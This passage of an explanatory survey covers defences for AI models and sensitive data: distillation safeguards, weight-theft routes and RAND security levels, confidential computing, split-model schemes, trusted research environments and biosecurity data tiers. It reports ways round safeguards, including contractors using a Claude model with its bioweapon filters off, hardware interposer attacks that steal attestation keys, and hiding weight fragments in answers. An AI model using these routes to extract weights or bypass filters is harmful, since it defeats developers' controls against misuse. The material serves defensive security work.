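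Libon and colleagues point out that researchers have repeatedly broken other kinds of defences, including filters against harmful prompts, by tailoring attacks to them. They also cite Allouah and others, who found antidistillation defences much less effective when the student gave more weight to the most useful traces. Ma and colleagues got the opposite result with a similar strategy, so the outcome may depend on the defence or on how the copier picks the traces.

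### Anthropic's safeguards of October 2026

Anthropic claims a much larger effect, in real traffic, than most of these experiments found. According to its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026), early evidence suggests that new methods have cut the amount of data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%.

The safeguards mainly protect Claude's hidden reasoning, which outsiders had found ways to recover. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes three parts:

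- Anthropic controls how reasoning data moves between accounts.
- A two-stage *classifier*, a program that sorts requests into categories, blocks attempts to extract the reasoning.
- Persistent offenders face bans, limits on use and charges for blocked requests.

Anthropic says the system wrongly flags less than 0.1% of honest use, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. It also says the system is about as robust as the safeguards that stop Claude from helping to build biological weapons. The company has banned tens of thousands of accounts. If the 0.1% applies to individual requests, a service that handles 100 million honest requests a day could wrongly block up to 100,000 of them.

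These figures come from Anthropic, which can count only the copying it notices. If a copier found a new way to collect data without being noticed, the reduction would look larger than it was. A 90% cut would also leave a lot of data. A tenth of the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba would be about 15 million, nearly the total for the three companies it accused in February. This comparison is rough because the reported cut is in reasoning data, not the number of exchanges. Copiers can also still train on Claude's final answers.

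The Tribune reports that Anthropic has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic. A smaller provider might struggle to afford that, and if it hosts a similarly capable model, copiers can go there instead.

### Contracts, bills and shared warnings

Under their terms of service, providers can already close a copier's account and sue for breach of contract, but a lawsuit is little use against someone who signed up under a false name in another country.

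The White House addressed the problem in April 2026 in a memo known as NSTM-4. According to 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, a news report from Taiwan, the memo describes foreign distillation campaigns as a threat to national security and two existing laws, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Defend Trade Secrets Act, as inadequate against large-scale copying. The memo sets out the administration's position, but only Congress can fill a gap in the law.

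The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill before Congress, would create a public list of organisations that extract models' abilities without permission, as a basis for sanctions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it without objection by late July. It had apparently not become law by 15 November, when Hansen (2026) urged the government to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Hansen also wants the government to put the Chinese companies on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named foreign organisations.

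A second, more modest proposal would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, help companies counter distillation. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported on 22 October that the bill had support from members of both parties and would also bring companies together to discuss cyber defence. NIST's guidance wouldn't punish anyone, but it might help providers that can't afford to develop their own detectors.

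Companies can also warn each other about suspicious internet addresses, payment details and patterns of requests. Anthropic had some help of this kind with the campaigns it reported in February. The Tribune reports that Anthropic wants model developers and cloud companies across the industry to cooperate. Such cooperation would make it harder for a banned copier to move to another provider, but a customer wrongly flagged by one company could lose access to several.

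The main objection to the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act is that it could cover legitimate research. 何 reports that its definition of extraction relies heavily on whether someone broke the provider's terms of service. These are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time. If a provider forbade academics to train small models on its answers, a university that trained one anyway might meet the definition.

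Critics of the bill suggest that it apply only to cases involving both deliberate account fraud and systematic copying of a model's abilities. This would cover the fake-account campaigns that Anthropic describes, but not an academic who uses one account under their own name. The critics also want explicit protection for open-source development and safety research, and a public summary of the evidence against each organisation on the list. Without that summary, the government might rely on accusations from AI companies that nobody else can check.

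Technical defences can obstruct research too. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that shared randomness would give less varied answers to academics who test a model through many accounts. They recommend that providers offer these researchers separate, approved access without the defence. Any provider could do this without waiting for Congress.

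## Protecting hosted weights from theft and from the host

Rate limits, rewritten traces and watermarks do not protect against a thief who copies the weights file. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study, cites a training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, but puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief would also need the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), but might be able to work it out from the file.

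### How a thief could reach the file

RAND interviewed 32 people, including security staff at leading AI companies and government specialists, and listed 38 routes by which someone could steal weights. Two are the query-based methods already described, extraction and distillation. Others are ordinary hacking methods, such as exploiting outdated software or tricking an employee out of a password. Some need physical access. For example, a $180 device that looks like a USB cable gives an attacker full remote control of a computer. The list also includes bribery, getting an accomplice hired, and military takeover.

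Strong protection against one route of theft doesn't protect the weights against the others. A company might encrypt its main copy and guard the building, but still have the model stolen because an engineer left a second copy on an ordinary server. RAND judged eight of the routes feasible only for attackers with the resources of a state, so a company that worries mainly about criminals may not have considered them.

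Weights are easier to guard than a developer's research methods because the file is very large and most people who work with a model need only its answers. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that an employee can give away some of a developer's methods in a brief conversation.

### Leaks by trusted recipients

Neither of the two best-known leaks of model weights required hacking the developer. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the files. In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of Mistral, confirmed that it was an older Mistral model leaked by an employee of an early-access customer. He said the copy carried a watermark, which might help identify the leaker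 but couldn't undo the leak.

In both cases the developer had given the weights to outsiders it trusted, so neither leak contradicts the *International AI Safety Report*'s finding of no confirmed theft.

The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of recipients. Suppose each has a 1% chance of leaking the file in a given year, independently of the others. With 10 recipients, the chance of at least one leak is about 10%. With 100, it is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. Careful vetting lowers the 1%, but one careless or disloyal person on any recipient's staff can still leak the file.

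### RAND's five security levels

RAND grouped attackers by their resources and defined a security level (SL) for each group. The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL3 also has the protections of SL1 and SL2.

| Level | Whom it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | A second login check besides the password, records of who opened sensitive files |
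| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, tracking of every copy, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers, who can mount more than 100 a year | Limits on outbound data built into hardware, protected memory, four independent layers |
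| SL5 | Most of the few top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

SL2 does not cover insider threats, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 addresses them by reducing the number of people who can open the weights file and limiting what those people can do with it. Some of the experts thought the weights could never be secure unless fewer than a few dozen people had access, while others thought so small a number was unnecessary or impractical.

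RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. A company can store a spare copy of the weights on an isolated network, but the copy that customers use must be connected to an outside network, and available products could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined state. RAND expected that SL5 would probably require help from national security agencies.

The scheme is least certain at its upper levels. Some of the experts thought SL3's measures would keep out everyone, while others thought no system would ever seriously hinder a top state operation. RAND also assumed that the thief was a foreign government working in secret, and protecting weights is harder for a developer whose own government might send officers to its data centre.

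### What developers say about their own security

By 2025, the argument that leading models were safe to offer depended partly on keeping their weights secure. The newsletter post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said their most powerful models might substantially help extremists, though not states, to make biological weapons. Filters on the interface help prevent this only if extremists can't get the weights.

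In May 2025, Anthropic described ASL-3, a security standard intended partly to protect weights from theft. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated in October 2026, says Anthropic aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" but can't promise a particular level of effectiveness against future attackers.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends stronger security than this for all developers. It says that security roughly at RAND's SL4 would probably be needed for models that could replace the few experts able to design new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate the work of large research teams. Anthropic says it can't commit to following this recommendation unilaterally. Its own plan for the weapons threshold promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3.

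Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended RAND security levels from SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model could do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company hardened its training systems with isolation and network controls before releasing its Astra model, but doesn't give a RAND level. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stronger protection of weights among the new rules for work on Astra.

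Outsiders can only estimate how much protection these measures provide. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, another newsletter, puts leading companies at about SL3, which is enough to protect against criminals and insiders but not states. RAND says more cautiously in its 2026 follow-up that most leading developers might already take the measures required at the lower levels. Companies have a good reason to be vague, since details would help attackers, and Anthropic leaves some out of its public roadmap for that reason. As a result, the public has to take much of their security on trust.

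Anthropic's plans for isolated networks are unsettled. In May 2026, it doubted that such networks would be feasible in the next year or two. By October, it had built prototypes to find out how much the isolation would slow its staff down, and it planned to run some of its models in isolated environments "in the near future". The prototypes did not have a matching level of physical security. Anthropic has since added the physical security of data centres to a set of goals due by July 2027.

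An incident that Anthropic learned of in April 2026 illustrates why developers care so much about protecting the weights. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key. For about two weeks, the key let them use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and closed off the access the same day. Nobody took any weights. If the contractors had copied them, Anthropic could have fixed the flaw but could not have withdrawn the model.

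### Slowing the file down

A host can make theft slower by limiting how much data leaves the machines that hold the weights. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte (8 bits) each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The time needed to send it out is

$$t = \frac{8 \times 10^{12} \text{ bits}}{\text{bits per second}}$$

This takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second, the speed of an ordinary home connection, and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

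Text needs very little bandwidth, so a strict limit on outgoing data may not affect customers. If one group of servers runs a copy of the model and produces 10,000 tokens a second for all its users, at about four bytes each, the text takes up 0.32 megabits per second. Under a limit of 1 megabit per second, a thief would have only the remaining 0.68 and would need about 136 days to copy the weights.

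But a large provider runs many copies. If it had 1,000 such groups and the thief controlled them all, the thief could take a different piece of the file from each and finish in a little over three hours. The host therefore has to limit the total across all groups, which gets harder as the service grows. Services that return images or video also need far more bandwidth. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about these limits. Some called them extremely useful and nearly painless, while others thought they were ineffective and very damaging to honest use.

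SL4 requires a hardware limit because an attacker who controls the server could switch off a software one. The limit only delays theft over the network. RAND notes that most advanced hacking groups remain in a network for years before anyone discovers them, so a 93-day delay helps only a host that is watching for unusual traffic. The limit also does not stop someone from physically stealing a hard drive.

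A patient thief might hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers, for example by controlling which of several plausible words the model picks. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights. Its stated purpose is to protect the integrity of the model's output, but such a check should also make it harder to hide data in answers.

### Running weights on someone else's machine

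A developer that runs its model on rented machines or at a customer's site also has to worry about the host, which can normally read everything in the machine's memory, including the weights. *Confidential computing* is meant to prevent this by running the model in memory that the machine's operator can't read. The process has five steps:

1. Encrypt the weights. The developer sends the host a scrambled file and keeps the key on its own server. The host can store and copy the file but can't use it.
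2. Start the protected program. The host loads the software that will run the model. The processor calculates a *measurement*, a short fingerprint of that software, which changes if anyone alters a single line.
3. Attest. The processor signs the measurement with a secret key that traces back to its manufacturer. The developer checks that the signature comes from a genuine processor and that the fingerprint is the one it expected. It needs similar evidence from the graphics processors that do most of the calculation.
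4. Release the key. If the evidence is good, the developer's server sends the decryption key in a form that only this protected program can open.
5. Compute. The program decrypts the weights inside protected memory and answers requests. Data travelling between the main processor and the graphics processors stays encrypted.

Attestation identifies the software a host is running but doesn't show that the software is safe. If the host secretly adds a line of code that saves the weights to disk, the program's fingerprint no longer matches the approved one, so the developer doesn't release the key and the host can't decrypt the weights. But if the approved program already contains a flaw that lets the host extract the weights, the fingerprint still matches and the developer releases the key.

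Protection adds less than 7% to the time of most language-model requests on Nvidia's Hopper processors, according to research cited by Zhou and colleagues. The delay comes mainly from encrypting data as it moves between processors, and it almost disappears for large models and long texts. Nvidia has since replaced Hopper with newer processors, on which the slowdown may differ.

RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the next big step for weight security, although in mid-2024 they didn't consider it ready for commercial use. The same technique can protect a model on the customer's own hardware. Zhou and colleagues mention one such system, TransLinkGuard, but its developers had not shown it working on models with 7 billion or more weights.

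### Attacks by someone who can touch the machine

Three attacks published in autumn 2025 exposed a serious weakness. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that the attacker fits between a computer's processor and its memory chips.

- *Battering RAM*, from a team led by KU Leuven in Belgium, used a board costing about $50. It behaves normally while the machine starts up, then redirects memory addresses so that the attacker can get at protected data. It worked against protections from both Intel and AMD.
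- *WireTap*, from researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, recorded encrypted data on its way to memory. Intel's encryption turned the same value at the same address into the same scrambled text every time, so the researchers could recognise repeated values. They used these patterns to recover the secret key with which the processor signs its attestations.
- *TEE.fail*, also from Georgia Tech and Purdue, extended this to newer machines with DDR5 memory, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The researchers could also use the stolen keys to defeat the attestation of Nvidia's graphics processors.

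Stealing the signing key is worse than reading some of the memory, because a host with that key can run any program and sign a statement that the approved program is running in protected memory. The developer checks the statement, finds nothing wrong and sends the decryption key for the weights, which the host can then use to read them.

Intel and AMD responded that their products weren't designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind. That limit is reasonable for a bank that trusts its cloud company but fears hackers, who would have to break into the building. It is much less reassuring for a developer who fears the host, because the host already has physical access to the machines. The developer could accept attestations only from data centres whose guards it trusts, or send its own inspectors, but it would then be relying on people as well as the processor.

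Zhou and colleagues point to other, long-known attacks that infer secrets from a program's timing or from how a processor guesses its next instructions. Confidential computing is still useful because it shuts out remote intruders and cloud staff who never touch the machines. RAND's SL4 combines it with many other measures, including guards and a ban on personal devices near the equipment, and the attacks of 2025 support that choice.

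### Computing on encrypted or divided numbers

Two mathematical techniques remove the need to trust the processor. With *homomorphic encryption*, a computer does arithmetic on encrypted numbers and produces an encrypted answer that only the holder of the key can read. With *multi-party computation*, several computers each hold a share of the numbers that is meaningless on its own, and they work out the answer together.

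Multiplying a secret 7 by a public 5 shows how the second technique works. One computer gets 3 and another gets 4, which add up to 7. Each multiplies its share by 5, giving 15 and 20, which add up to 35. In practice the shares are large random numbers, so neither computer learns anything about the 7. This example is easy because only one number is secret. To multiply two secrets or carry out the nonlinear steps in a neural network, the computers have to exchange many messages, which makes the method slow.

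These methods usually aim to hide the customer's prompt from the host, and Zhou and colleagues classify them as protection against the provider. In the two-party version, the customer also learns nothing about the weights beyond what the answers reveal. But the host normally still has the weights in readable form. A developer who doesn't trust a rented machine would have to encrypt or divide the weights as well, which is possible but adds work.

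PUMA, the first encrypted-computation method tested on a model with 7 billion weights, took about five minutes per token. At that speed, a 200-token answer takes nearly 17 hours. PUMA used three computers and relied on all of them following the rules, even if they tried to learn about the data. Only two of the eight encrypted-computation methods that Zhou and colleagues reviewed had been tried on a model that large, and leading models are far larger. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model with 700 billion would need more than eight hours per token. Better methods and processors could reduce this a great deal and still leave it far too slow for chat.

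### Splitting the model among many participants

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, May 2026) proposes giving up the mathematical guarantees in return for speed. Many participants train and run a model together, each holding a few consecutive layers, and nobody ever has the whole file. Long and colleagues, who work at Pluralis Research, want volunteers to be able to train a large model and share the income from it, which won't work if any of them can leave with a copy.

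Even when the layers are divided among participants, one participant could collect every piece by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under different names. The proposal therefore changes the pieces at regular intervals without changing the model's answers.

Suppose a model has two pieces. The first multiplies its input by 6 and the second multiplies the result by 5, so the whole model multiplies by 30. At the first change, the system doubles the first number and halves the second, giving 12 and 2.5. At the second change, it multiplies the first number by 5 and divides the second by 5, giving 60 and 0.5. The model still multiplies by 30 after each change. But a thief who copied the first piece after the first change and the second piece after the second change has 12 and 0.5, a model that multiplies by 6 instead of 30.

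In the real system, the multipliers are large random tables of numbers, and the participants discard them after each change. Because of the same algebra, Carlini and colleagues could not recover the exact last layer of OpenAI's models. Newcomers must also wait for two changes before joining, so a thief can't leave and immediately return for a neighbouring piece that still fits the first.

Long and colleagues tested this on two open models with about half a billion and 1 billion weights. After 10,000 changes, the models predicted text as well as before. A change every 30 seconds slowed answers by 3% and used 10% more memory on the graphics processors. At that rate, 10,000 changes take about three and a half days, so a service that ran for months would go well beyond the test. Commercial providers often store weights in fewer bits, which makes rounding errors build up faster, though the paper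 proposes ways to control this.

A thief can also try to repair mismatched pieces by training them further. In the tests, this took at least 60% as much text as training the model from scratch. That is a strong deterrent compared with an ordinary leak, which saves the thief the entire cost of training. But if training costs are proportional to the amount of text, the thief might still save up to 40%, which would be tens of millions of dollars for a leading model.

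The scheme depends on no attacker controlling more than a small share of the machines, because enough participants working together could combine the current pieces. It also doesn't protect users' privacy, since whoever runs the first piece receives the prompt. Unusually, the code and training data can be public while the weights are not, the reverse of most open-weight models.

| Method | What it hides | Speed | Main weakness |
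|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Weights and prompts from the machine's operator | Under 7% slower for most requests on Hopper | A host with physical access can attack the hardware |
| Homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation | Prompts from the host; weights too, if the developer also encrypts or divides them | About five minutes per token for a model with 7 billion weights in PUMA | Far too slow for current leading models |
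| Splitting with regular changes | The complete set of weights from every participant | 3% slower in tests on small models | Participants can conspire, and prompts remain visible |

### What customers can do for themselves

All of these methods need the cooperation of whoever runs the model. Zhou and colleagues examined ten cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider and found that customers couldn't adopt any of them on their own. For example, a travel company that sends complaints to a hosted model can't turn on confidential computing in the provider's data centre or check an attestation that the provider doesn't publish.

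Six of the 20 defences against providers in the survey work without the provider's help. One is the kind of statistical audit that Gao and others ran on the Llama hosts. The other five change what the customer sends. The travel company could replace a passenger's name with a random one, or have a small model on its own computers deal with the sensitive details. This hides names better than it hides meaning. For example, a complaint about missing a chemotherapy appointment reveals an illness even if the passenger's name has been changed. Answers also become less useful as the company disguises more of what it sends.

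Some providers voluntarily let others check their systems. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests from Apple devices, combines attestation with published copies of its software and doesn't keep users' data after answering. But none of the seven groups of standards and laws that Zhou and colleagues compared, including the EU's AI Act, requires providers to let customers verify which model handled their request.

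A developer that rents computers from a cloud company can use confidential computing only if the company offers it. A large developer can negotiate for this or build its own data centres, as Anthropic is now doing. A developer that runs its own data centres no longer has to protect its weights from a separate host, but it has to guard the buildings itself.

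## Training on data that cannot be downloaded

A hospital that lets outsiders build models on its patient records has to let them work with the data in detail without letting them take a copy. Removing names from the records would not make copies safe to release. OpenSAFELY, a platform for analysing patient records held by family doctors in England, warns that someone misusing records without names could still find a celebrity's entire health record by searching for facts that are already public.

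The usual solution is a *trusted research environment* (TRE), a secure computing facility where approved users run their code on the data and can take out only results that have been checked. Health researchers already rely on several TREs. Some biosecurity researchers now want to use them for data that could help someone train a dangerous biological model.

### One project, from application to release

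A team at the University of Oxford builds OpenSAFELY's software. It runs inside the data centres of TPP and Optum, the two companies that hold most English family doctors' records, so the records do not have to move. Until February 2026, researchers could use the platform only to study COVID-19, but the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY news* (2026) announced that the platform would accept other topics.

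Suppose a researcher wants a model that predicts which asthma patients will need hospital treatment. The project would go like this:

1. Application. The researcher explains how the project would benefit the public, and shows that it has ethics approval and funding. NHS England, which is legally responsible for the service, decides whether to approve it.
2. Writing code. The researcher writes the analysis using *dummy data*, randomly generated records with the same structure as the real ones. Anyone can do this on their own computer, even before applying.
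3. Sending code in. Once the code runs without errors on the dummy data, the researcher submits it. The system packages it with the software it needs and sends it to the data centre. A public log records who ran what, and when.
4. Isolated computation. The code runs on the real records without the researcher ever seeing them. If the model is a logistic regression with ten features, the result is 11 numbers and perhaps some tables showing how well it predicts.
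5. Output check. The researcher views the results inside the secure environment, using a tool called Airlock, and writes an explanation of each file they want to take out. Two trained checkers then mark every file as approved, approved subject to change, or rejected.
6. Release. When both checkers have approved a file, the researcher receives it. The researcher must also publish the code, usually with the results.

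The checkers look for results that reveal something about a person without naming them. Suppose one table shows that 41 people with asthma in a small town went to hospital, and another shows that 40 of them were under 100. Each table looks harmless on its own, but anyone who knows the town's only centenarian can subtract one count from the other and learn that this person has asthma and went to hospital. A checker could ask the researcher to round the counts or drop one of the tables.

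The Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025) reports that most output checks take under 30 minutes and that researchers hear back about most requests in less than seven days. But each new set of results needs another check, so five rounds at seven days each would add five weeks to a project.

### The Five Safes

Most British TREs organise their rules around the *Five Safes*, a list of questions about any proposed use of sensitive data. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Regulatory guidance* credits the framework to Britain's Office for National Statistics. The table shows OpenSAFELY's answer to each question.

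| Safe | Question | OpenSAFELY's answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | Can we trust these users? | Background checks on new users, and compulsory training |
| Projects | Is this an appropriate and lawful use? | Ethics approval, likely public benefit, and a decision by NHS England |
| Data | Could the data itself identify someone? | Names, addresses and dates of birth removed, though OpenSAFELY assumes people could still identify patients |
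| Settings | Does the facility prevent misuse and mistakes? | Code runs at a distance, and researchers never see the records |
| Outputs | Could the results identify someone? | Two people check every file before it leaves |

According to the Five Safes website, custodians must judge the five together. A weakness in one can be acceptable if the others make up for it. OpenSAFELY's data is not very safe on its own because it covers nearly everyone in England in great detail, and the platform therefore depends on its settings and output checks. A custodian that publishes a file for anyone to download cannot control who uses it or in what setting, so it must make the data itself almost harmless.

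UK Biobank, a charity that holds health and genetic data from 500,000 British volunteers, was weak in the last two. It vetted researchers, removed names from its data and had an online platform for analysis. But in March, medConfidential's *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) claimed that the platform ran "seemingly without output checking". medConfidential campaigns for medical privacy and often criticises health researchers, but events soon supported its claim. British minister Ian Murray's *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons* (2026) reported on 23 April that sellers had advertised UK Biobank data on Alibaba's shopping sites in China. At least one of the three listings appeared to cover all 500,000 volunteers.

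Murray said the charity had traced the data to research institutions with access to it, so the leak may not have required a break-in, although SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach* calls it an attack. A ban on downloads might therefore have prevented the leak, while better passwords would have done little. The charity quickly stopped downloads. Murray also said the vendor did not believe anyone had bought the data.

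Before that, researchers had been accidentally posting UK Biobank data on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to an investigation by The Guardian described in GeekWeek's *Alarm wokół UK Biobank. Badacze mogli przypadkowo publikować wrażliwe dane zdrowotne*. Journals increasingly ask scientists to publish their code, and some scientists had uploaded patient data along with it. One file listed hospital diagnoses and their dates for more than 400,000 people. With a volunteer's permission, The Guardian's journalists found what appeared to be that person's record using only their month and year of birth and details of a major operation.

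OpenSAFELY's researchers also publish their code, but they write it using dummy data and never hold the real records, so they have no patient data to upload by mistake.

### How much people use these facilities

By spring 2026, analysts from 30 organisations had used OpenSAFELY for more than 200 projects and published over 100 outputs, according to OpenSAFELY (2026). Its main results were about COVID-19, including who was most at risk and how well vaccines worked.

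The *SAIL Databank* offers a similar service for Welsh records. SAIL's *Apply to work with the data* promises a decision from an independent panel in about 12 weeks, which it calls one of the fastest processes for data on this scale. It may take longer if a dataset's owner must also approve the project. Researchers must agree the project's scope and cost with SAIL before applying for a grant.

The American *N3C enclave* began as a collection of COVID-19 records and now draws on more than 90 institutions. It is operated by NCATS, a government agency, whose *N3C Community Forum* (2026) reports that the enclave held over 60 terabytes of data and 1,034 projects when the agency backed it up. One organisation links records belonging to the same patient, another cleans the data, and a third runs the research environment. Researchers see only the data their project needs. They may not take out any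 individual patient's record, even with the name removed.

All of these figures come from the facilities themselves. They show that hundreds of teams can do useful statistical work on records they never receive. Most of that work produces tables, graphs and small models, whose results a person can read.

### Building a large model inside

Large models are harder to accommodate because training them takes many graphics processors and nobody can check the resulting file by reading it. An output checker can look at the 11 numbers in the asthma model and see that they don't identify anyone. But a checker who read all 7 billion weights of a language model still wouldn't know whether it could repeat a patient's record.

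Researchers in Britain have already run into this problem with a model they trained on NHS patient records inside a secure environment managed by NHS England. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) says that the environment had released no outputs when the project was paused for breaking the rules, and questions the basis for the researchers' public claims of success. This is a critic's account, and the group's complaint about the rules is separate from whether the model works. But the case does show that training a model inside a TRE does not settle what anyone may take out.

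medConfidential thinks that the model should stay. Researchers could test it inside and release what they learned, for example that a drug helps one group of patients more than another. This would work well for a model whose purpose is to discover something. It would work less well for one that doctors want to consult about each new patient, because somebody has to run it every time.

The facility could keep the weights and host the model for doctors to query. Like a commercial API provider, it would then face the problem of users who try to extract information through their queries.

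### The Biosecurity Data Levels

The fear with data about dangerous viruses is that a model will gain dangerous abilities from it, whereas the main fear with medical records is that a result will expose a patient. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five *Biosecurity Data Levels* (BDLs), which sort data by how much it might help a model gain such abilities. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University is one of the lead authors. The team published a shorter version in *Science* the same month.

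Each level keeps the technical controls of the levels below it and adds more:

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Who gets access | Technical controls added |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing of particular concern; this covers the vast majority of biological data | Anyone | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users under managed access | Access logs, detection of unusual behaviour, download limits, risk scores, a record of the user's purpose |
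| BDL-2 | Properties of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with an accredited identity | Physical security keys, monitoring across institutions, hidden marks in the data |
| BDL-3 | Properties of viruses likely to infect people | Users with approval for a specific use | A TRE with confidential computing, checks on typing and cursor movements, decoy data, instant risk scores |
| BDL-4 | Properties that make possible pandemic viruses more dangerous than natural ones | Users who have passed screening in advance | A TRE that also records where data came from, uses facial recognition, and shares learning across institutions |

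At the lower levels, researchers could still download data, so the controls would mainly record who downloaded it and help trace leaks. At BDL-3 and BDL-4, researchers would have to work inside a trusted research environment (TRE).

Some of these controls would catch different people. A physical key stops a stranger with a stolen password, but not a scientist who has the key and wants to misuse the data. That scientist could be caught by decoys, which are fake records that look real but contain a subtle biological impossibility. Honest projects would have little reason to open them, but a person who copies everything would probably set off an alarm.

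Bloomfield and colleagues want to apply the levels narrowly, and only to newly created data. They would also lift restrictions on data about a virus causing a serious outbreak, so that scientists can share results quickly. Pannu told Axios in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that legitimate researchers should have access, but that "we shouldn't be posting it anonymously on the internet".

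The proposal might also suit people who favour open weights. If nobody can get the data needed to retrain a biological model for harmful uses, publishing the model is less risky. Developers could then release more of their models and rely less on built-in safeguards.

### Why the weights would have to stay inside

Bloomfield and colleagues would bar researchers from exporting the raw weights of any model trained on high-hazard data. They state this rule only briefly, but the reasons for it follow from the rest of their argument.

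Most importantly, the proposal treats training data as the source of a model's abilities. A model trained on BDL-4 data might have the very abilities the restrictions are meant to contain. If a researcher could download its weights, guarding the data would achieve little. The weights may even be more useful to a malicious person than the data, because somebody else has already done the training.

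The weights might also contain some of the training data, since models can memorise examples. The paper recommends that TREs guard against this, but once a custodian has released the weights, it can no longer limit how many times someone tries to extract the examples.

Copying is also far easier than producing the data. Measuring how a virus behaves takes a laboratory, money and skilled staff. Bloomfield and colleagues consider this difficulty one reason to control data, because computing power and code are now widely available. A leaked model would let people avoid making the measurements themselves.

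Checkers at such a facility would need new skills, because a privacy expert who can spot a table that identifies a patient might not recognise a dangerous sequence or a useful laboratory instruction. The proposal therefore adds a biosecurity check and would limit releases to totals, statistics and carefully checked summaries. The TRE could require safety tests before releasing a model and set rules on how developers use it.

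### Limits of the proposal

Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that TREs have a proven record with health statistics but not with large AI training runs. A large run might need its own cluster of processors or a partnership with a major cloud company. In a partnership, the cloud company would be another party with physical access to the machines, and the hardware attacks of 2025 would matter here too.

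Confidential computing may not solve this. It can hide data from a machine's operator while a program runs, but researchers also need to examine the data, find errors in it and test ideas. Bloomfield and colleagues say that durably masking data throughout research is an unsolved problem that "may be very difficult or impossible". They also note that most academics lack the necessary hardware.

Several other controls are also unfinished. Hidden marks may not survive editing or laboratory work. Systems that look for unusual behaviour need a good record of normal behaviour, which custodians don't yet have. Recognising people by how they type takes months of observation for each user.

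A more basic problem is that the levels assume a model needs dangerous data to gain the corresponding ability. Early tests support this assumption, since models trained without viral data did worse on viral tasks. But Bloomfield and colleagues point out that some models already use genetic sequences alone to predict how well a virus will survive and spread, without the laboratory measurements that the higher levels mainly protect. If a model could infer the restricted information from large amounts of unrestricted data, the strictest controls would protect data that models didn't need. The researchers say the framework would then need revision, and they call for experiments that add or remove particular kinds of data and measure the effect.

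Restricting only new data leaves another gap, because anyone can still download what is already online and use it to fine-tune a published model. The levels would become more useful over time if new data turned out to be much better than old data, and less useful if the old data was already good enough.

### Keeping the data at each site

A TRE usually brings code to one central collection of data, or to a few large ones. *Federated learning* instead trains a single model on data that stays at many sites, such as hospitals. A coordinator sends the current model to each hospital. The hospital calculates how the weights should change to better fit its own patients' data and sends back only those changes, called an *update*. The coordinator combines the updates, adjusts the model and sends it out again.

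This sounds safe because no record leaves a hospital, but an update can contain enough information to reconstruct one. Suppose a model predicts how many days a patient will stay in hospital:

$$\text{days} = 0.1 \times \text{age} + 2 \times \text{diabetes} + 1$$

Diabetes is 1 for patients who have it and 0 for those who don't. A hospital trains on one patient, who is 60 and has diabetes. The model predicts 9 days, but the patient stayed for 4, so the error is 5. With the standard method for this kind of model, the amount of change for each weight is the error multiplied by that weight's input. The amount for the final constant is the error alone. The hospital therefore sends:

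- 5 × 60 = 300 for age
- 5 × 1 = 5 for diabetes
- 5 for the constant

The coordinator can recover the patient's whole record without receiving it. It divides the first two numbers by the third to get 60 and 1, the patient's age and diabetes status. It also knows the model, so it can calculate the predicted stay of 9 days and subtract the error of 5 to get the actual stay of 4 days.

Training on more patients at once makes each patient's data harder to recover. Suppose the hospital adds a 40-year-old without diabetes who stayed for 6 days, when the model predicted 5. The error is −1, so this patient contributes −40, 0 and −1, and the combined update is 260, 5 and 4. Dividing the first two numbers by the third now gives an age of 65 and a diabetes value of 1.25, which fit neither patient.

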